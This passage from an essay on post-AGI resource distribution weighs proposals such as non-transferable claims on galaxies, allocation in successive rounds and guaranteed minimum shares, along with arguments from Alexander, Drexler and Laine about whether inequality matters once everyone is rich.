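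The critic compared the epilogue to Russia's privatisation of state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in these companies, and most sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the economy.

The comparison is useful but not exact. Many Russians sold during a severe economic crisis, when they needed cash. In *AI 2040*, everyone has a large income by the time claims on galaxies exist, so few people would have to sell. But they might still sell cheaply because, as in Russia, they have little idea what the asset is worth or what to do with it.

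How concentrated ownership becomes depends on the price of a galaxy. A rough estimate on LessWrong puts all the world's assets at $500 trillion and the matter that humanity can reach at about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or 2.5 for each person alive. If the galaxies together were worth as much as the world's assets, each would cost $25,000. At that price, a rich minority that owned half of the world's assets could buy only half the galaxies, even if it spent everything. At $250 each, it could buy all of them for 2% of its wealth. According to the same estimate, $250 is roughly the lowest price that would last, because later governments would probably declare a cheaper sale unfair and cancel it.

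A reader of *AI 2040* argued that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people, even if they cared only a little about their part of the universe. This is right if most people hold out for a high price, but someone who will never see their galaxy and can't think of a use for it may accept $250.

The critic's first remedy is to make the claims *inalienable* (non-transferable), so people couldn't sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Many laws already work this way. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, most countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery. The critic agreed with the forecasters that massive redistribution is politically unrealistic, but a ban on sales doesn't require any, because it takes nothing from the rich.

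Fixing each person's share prevents trades that would benefit both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill's bargain, in which most people keep only the Milky Way, would be illegal, and billions of people would have to keep galaxies they didn't want. The critic doubted that many galaxies would go unused, since almost anyone could at least have theirs mined and the output sent home.

That reply suggests a compromise in which Ben can sell each year's output but not the galaxy itself. Ann could still use most of what the galaxy produces, and Ben could change his mind the next year. The arrangement is more like a job, which a worker can leave, than like slavery. But it would work badly for projects that take millions of years, because Ann couldn't rely on Ben to renew the contract.

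Another reader pointed out that many people hold fanatical religious or secular beliefs, and doubted that it was wise to give them large parts of the universe. Someone else replied that people used to fight wars over religion, that agreeing to leave one another alone has worked better than most alternatives, and that few beliefs would stay rigid for more than a couple of thousand years anyway. But believers with obedient AI might tell it to keep them faithful forever, and others might copy them to prove their devotion. A ban on sales would make this problem slightly worse, because nobody could buy a galaxy from its owner and put it to better use.

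### Handing out the universe in rounds

The critic's second remedy is to leave most of space without an owner for now. People would first divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth, then later divide the next 1,000 light-years by some competition or civic process, and so on outwards. If matter were spread evenly, the second zone would contain seven times as much as the first and the tenth 271 times as much, so an unfair first round would matter very little in the end.

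The supplement's 10% rounds would also reduce the effect of a bad start. Suppose people divide the first 10% according to present wealth and the remaining 90% equally. Ann would finish with 51.1% and Ben with 48.9%, if we leave the AI aside.

Later rounds help Ben only if Ann can't use her winnings from the early ones to win again. Suppose there are ten rounds of 10% each, and after the first round, winnings are proportional to the square of what each person already has, a strong advantage of size like the one in the earlier example of competing owners. Ann gets 61% of the first round, 70% of the second and 97% of the last. Ben ends up with about 15% of the total, much less than if they had divided everything by wealth at the beginning. The critic accepted that people might use their resources to enhance their own abilities and that the rules would have to adjust for this. There would at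 least be time to notice such a problem and fix it before the next round.

Rounds also change how people behave before powerful AI arrives. If everyone keeps whatever they hold on a certain day, they have an incentive to grab as much as possible before then. The critic expected them to take reckless risks and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains. The supplement describes a similar danger, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the crucial years building up their own power instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

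The reward for altruists should counteract this, but the critic doubted that it would. Frightened people tend to accumulate wealth rather than behave well in the hope of a reward, and some would learn to fake altruism.

Enforcement could make a division permanent even if the law allowed changes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the supplement's idea of putting a guardian in every star system. The guardian would have to be powerful enough to defeat anyone there. It would respect a universal code that protects property and forbids, for example, attempts to destroy the universe. Its designers could let it collect taxes and change its rules after a legitimate vote.

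Whether this entrenches inequality depends on that last feature. A guardian with fixed rules would protect Ann's galaxies forever. One that followed new laws could take part in redistribution, but only slowly, since a law passed on Earth today would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of contact, after which nobody could correct the original division. Forethought itself describes the proposal as a lock-in event and recommends careful reflection before anyone finalizes the code.

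### A guaranteed minimum

A minimum share leaves much more room for change than an exact one. Suppose the law guarantees each of N people at least a fraction m of an equal share. Together, these guarantees take up a fraction m of what humans own, and the rest can go to anyone. If m is 20%, Ann and Ben are each guaranteed 9.9 points and can compete for the remaining 79.2. Either could end up ahead, so the rule doesn't entrench their ranking.

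But it doesn't prevent concentration very well either. With eight billion people and the same 20%, one person could own almost 80% of everything. Everyone else would have a fifth of an equal share and very little influence over how that person used the rest.

It also matters whether the minimum is a fixed amount of money or a share of the economy. If everyone gets $25,000 a year and the economy grows a hundredfold, the payment falls to a hundredth of its original share. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* avoids this by rising with the production of computing power, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million by 2035. Computing power is a reasonable measure of wealth in an economy that runs on AI, though it might not always be.

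A partial ban on sales could also guarantee a minimum. If everyone received 2.5 galaxies and could sell all but one, 40% of the universe would stay evenly divided and people could trade the other 60%. This would allow many of the bargains that a complete ban prevents, and nobody could sell their last galaxy in a moment of poor judgement. The ban would still rely on a government that kept its promises.

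### Do gaps matter when everyone is rich?

Alexander thinks that most of the people who worry about joining a "permanent underclass" are already well-off and have little to fear. In *Open Thread 415*, he points out that someone with $25,000 in the stock market would have $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold and their savings kept pace. People with no savings could keep their present standard of living if charity and government redistributed 1% of all wealth. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

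Alexander's argument is about amounts. Someone whose standard of living stayed the same through hundredfold growth would have lost 99% of their share, and he argues that they shouldn't mind very much. He had written in Astral Codex Ten that even under an oligarchy, the worst case might be owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. A neighbour's "20% bigger moon" may hurt someone's pride, but there are other kinds of status, such as that of Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai, who are not famous for being the richest people in the world.

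Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that people also have less reason to fight over shares when growth is enormous. Suppose two powers each own half of the world's resources and can multiply the total by 1,000 if they cooperate. If every doubling is worth the same to them, we can measure the value of an outcome by the natural logarithm of how many times richer it makes them.

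| Share of the new total | Times richer than before | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 7.5 |

A power that took 90% instead of half would get less than a tenth more value from the deal. If the attempt could start a war that destroyed all the new wealth, it would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 92%. Even with 10%, the loser would be 200 times richer than before.

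However, the logarithm doesn't fully support Drexler's conclusion. The difference between half and 90% is worth 0.6 on this scale, and it would be worth the same without any growth. Drexler recognises that going from $100 million to $200 million matters as much on a logarithmic scale as going from $100,000 to $200,000, though he thinks most people would care far more about the second. His argument therefore works best for people whose desire for more wealth falls faster than the logarithm implies as they get richer.

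The critic of *AI 2040* named time as a good that people might always want more of. Living and thinking use up energy that nobody can use again. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one galaxy, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. In the critic's view, the poor of the far future would have fewer luxuries and also die much earlier than the rich, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

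Growth answers this objection less well than it answers the others. An economy can grow a millionfold while people are still learning to use the resources around them, but the reachable universe contains a fixed amount of usable energy. Once people have divided all of it, a fixed share is a fixed amount, and Ben can get more only if someone else gets less.

How bad this is depends on how people value very long lives. When someone made the same point in an earlier discussion of Laine's essay, another commenter replied that a government might guarantee lifespan as a right, whatever a person owned, and doubted that doubling an already immense lifespan would make a life twice as good. The first commenter agreed that the owner of a single galaxy would live for an extremely long time. People who share the second commenter's doubt can accept large gaps between lives that long, unlike people who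 value every year equally.

The critic's other example is that rich countries have almost eliminated famine and plague, but people in them still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. Getting richer on average didn't prevent those deaths. They are a good argument for guaranteeing everyone a minimum that includes medical care and housing, but not for giving everyone the same amount.

Neither Alexander nor Drexler claims that unequal power is harmless. Alexander calls coups and rule by a handful of technology owners serious concerns, because they threaten democracy and freedom even if nobody is poor. Drexler describes the desire for power over others as a remaining problem. He believes that unequal powers could still defend themselves against one another, but says the subject needs more work. One reader of the LessWrong critique thought that wealth and power couldn't be kept separate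 for long, since the rich can pay for laws that make them richer. If that reader is right, a gap that doesn't harm Ben's standard of living today could threaten it later.

### What a society loses when nobody can rise

Laine's objection to a fixed distribution would apply even if everyone were comfortable and safe. He argues that much of the world's progress comes from people who start with little money or power and then do something extraordinary. The rich and powerful seldom push for big changes, because they are already doing well.

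Outsiders can succeed because talent is hard to buy. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, flew before Samuel Langley's much better-funded team did. Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Jeff Bezos, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. SpaceX's founder was already a multimillionaire, so this example shows only that someone with a smaller fortune can beat someone with a larger one. AI would remove this difficulty. An AI that is a gifted researcher can be copied for anyone who can pay for the computers, and an investor could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for a human founder.

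Laine's best case is a much richer, more unequal version of Norway in which almost nothing changes. Everyone lives well, and people's importance comes from what they or their ancestors did before AGI. About a year after the essay appeared, he complained that most readers had discussed personal savings and the gap between rich and poor, when he had mainly been writing about power, ambition and progress. He added that institutions grow stale as people learn to exploit their rules. In the past, the worst of them eventually collapsed or lost to invaders, but an AI-run economy might keep a stagnant society going indefinitely.

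Laine admits that he has no general theory of why a society needs this kind of movement. AI systems might supply new inventions and even new moral ideas without any human outsiders. Another writer on LessWrong disputed that the future would be static. When AI makes labour cheap, whatever is still scarce becomes valuable, and the people who control it may not be the ones who were rich before. This could change who is richest, though it offers little to someone who owns nothing scarce.

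If Laine is right, an equal baseline would not be enough. Even if Ann and Ben each owned half of what humans have, under a rule that neither may lose any of it, nothing Ben achieved could change his position. The collective reading wouldn't help him either if AI had made his work worthless. A minimum share would allow people to rise, but they would also need a way to do so that didn't depend on already being rich. Later rounds of allocation could provide one if the contest rewarded something other than wealth. Politics might be another, because Laine expects most people to keep wanting human politicians.
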